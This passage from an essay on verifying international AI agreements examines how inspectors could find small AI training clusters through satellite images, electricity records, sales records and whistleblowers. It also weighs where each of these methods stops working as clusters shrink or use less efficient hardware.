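In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by considering only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scope partly to leave smaller activities alone, and they warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Their plan therefore does not try to cover a cluster of 48 gaming cards, or even one of 500. Barnett and Scher take a middle position. They want regulators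 to monitor only as much compute as necessary to avoid the risks, and they expect less invasive methods to be easier to adopt.

That minimum is likely to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one H100-equivalent in about two and a half years to stay equally strict, and to a single RTX 5090 in a little over three. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and potentially into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. These restrictions have major drawbacks, but without them the agreement would eventually have to cover ordinary gaming computers or stop working.

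Barnett writes that regulators could respond to training across many small sites by lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might get around this.

### What satellites can see

An international inspector might start with satellite images, which require no cooperation from the owner or the host country. An AI data center's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

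According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling towers of a 10-megawatt site stand out because the building that holds its 10,000 H100-equivalents can be as small as 2,000 square meters, and small buildings rarely have them. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Air-cooled units, which serve 19% of commercial floor space in the US, are enough to cool an installation of 1,000 H100-equivalents. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs only the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

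Joshua Clymer's automated classifier, which looks for data centers in satellite images, showed the same pattern in a test. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

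Koopmanschap and Barten's study covers only specialized AI chips, not consumer GPUs or ordinary processors. Its physical reasoning still applies to that other hardware, because satellite images show cooling equipment and not the chips inside. But its conclusions about records don't apply to gaming cards, which have far more sellers and buyers. Every method is less reliable when owners deliberately conceal a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

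### Why mining sites confuse power records

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, while a data center's use is high and nearly constant. An electricity company could search its records for customers with this pattern.

Cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power around the clock too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 US mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, enough for about 75,000 H100s, and the largest sites reach 500 megawatts. Aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw heavy, constant power. A meter reading therefore can't show whether a site is mining Bitcoin, running AI models or both.

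Inspectors could settle this for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center, and 137 cryptocurrency mines would be no harder to visit. An inspector can easily tell a Bitcoin machine from a GPU server by looking at it. A mine full of graphics cards would be harder to check, because the same cards could mine one day and run a language model the next.

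Visits become impractical as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s. Millions of American businesses, including shops with large refrigerators, use electricity on that smaller scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that power use probably wouldn't reveal a site with 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

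### Records and people

Inspectors would depend mainly on paperwork and on people willing to talk to find clusters smaller than about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rated how useful various methods would be for finding clusters within a country. They also set a target date for registering clusters of each size, counted from the start of the agreement.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target date | Very useful methods | Somewhat useful methods |
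|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews | Power records, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Satellite images, paying owners to move chips, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, paying owners to move chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Sales records, firmware that reports a chip's location, whistleblowers |
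| 16 | Year 2 | Owners' reports, paying owners to move chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Inspections, sales records, interviews, firmware that reports a chip's location, whistleblowers |
| 1 | Never | None | None |

These are the drafters' judgments, not test results, and they seem to have had data-center GPUs in mind. Their forecast that inspectors would quickly register most chips relies on the known sizes of AI supercomputers, which are weak evidence about gaming cards. Owners' reports, which someone planning to break the rules won't file, are the only method rated very useful at every size from 16 up.

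Large projects are more likely to have witnesses. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could set them up quickly, but how well they work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale training network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. Keeping them all quiet would be close to impossible.

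One person could maintain a single cluster slightly over the limit, such as 50 gaming cards, without anyone else having to know what it was for. But that person would have trouble doing anything the agreement bans, because 50 RTX 4090s would take almost four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The most worrying case is many such clusters working together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that low-communication methods make projects harder to detect and shut down.

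### How inefficient hardware gives itself away

Older and repurposed hardware uses more electricity for the same training, so a site full of it is easier to find. The next table compares five kinds of chip by peak floating-point speed. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s is about 43% more than the chips alone use at 700 watts each, with the extra power going to servers and cooling. The table adds the same 43% overhead to the other hardware, except for Rubin, whose 2,500 watts already include overhead. The mining card performs 20 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 109 watts, and the V80 uses at most 190 watts.

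| Hardware | Power needed to match 10,000 H100s in training | H100s that a 10-megawatt site could match |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 6 MW | 16,000 |
| H100 | 10 MW | 10,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 39 MW | 2,600 |
| Typical old mining card | 77 MW | 1,300 |
| Alveo V80 FPGA card | 153 MW | 650 |

If satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, they could find a cluster of RTX 5090s that trains only as fast as 2,600 H100s, or a cluster of old mining cards that trains only as fast as about 1,300. Real clusters of gaming cards would probably train even more slowly for the same power, because their slow links would leave them idle part of the time while they still used some power.

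The newest chips have the opposite effect. A 10-megawatt site of Rubins can do 60% more training than an H100 site of the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same amount of computing becomes harder to detect. The draft agreement would ban the design of more efficient AI chips partly for this reason. That would be drastic, since efficient chips also save a great deal of electricity.

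The power penalty is smaller when the hardware generates text for one user, because memory bandwidth then matters most. Four V80 FPGAs nearly match an H100's bandwidth and draw 760 watts, slightly more than the H100's 700. Two RTX 5090s have slightly more bandwidth than an H100 and draw 1,150 watts. Electricity use would therefore be much less useful for finding a site that ran thousands of copies of a downloaded model on FPGAs.

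Power records are almost useless near the treaty's limit, whatever the hardware. The 37 RTX 5090s that an owner could keep without monitoring draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. One more card would put the owner over the limit and add less than 3% to the electricity bill.
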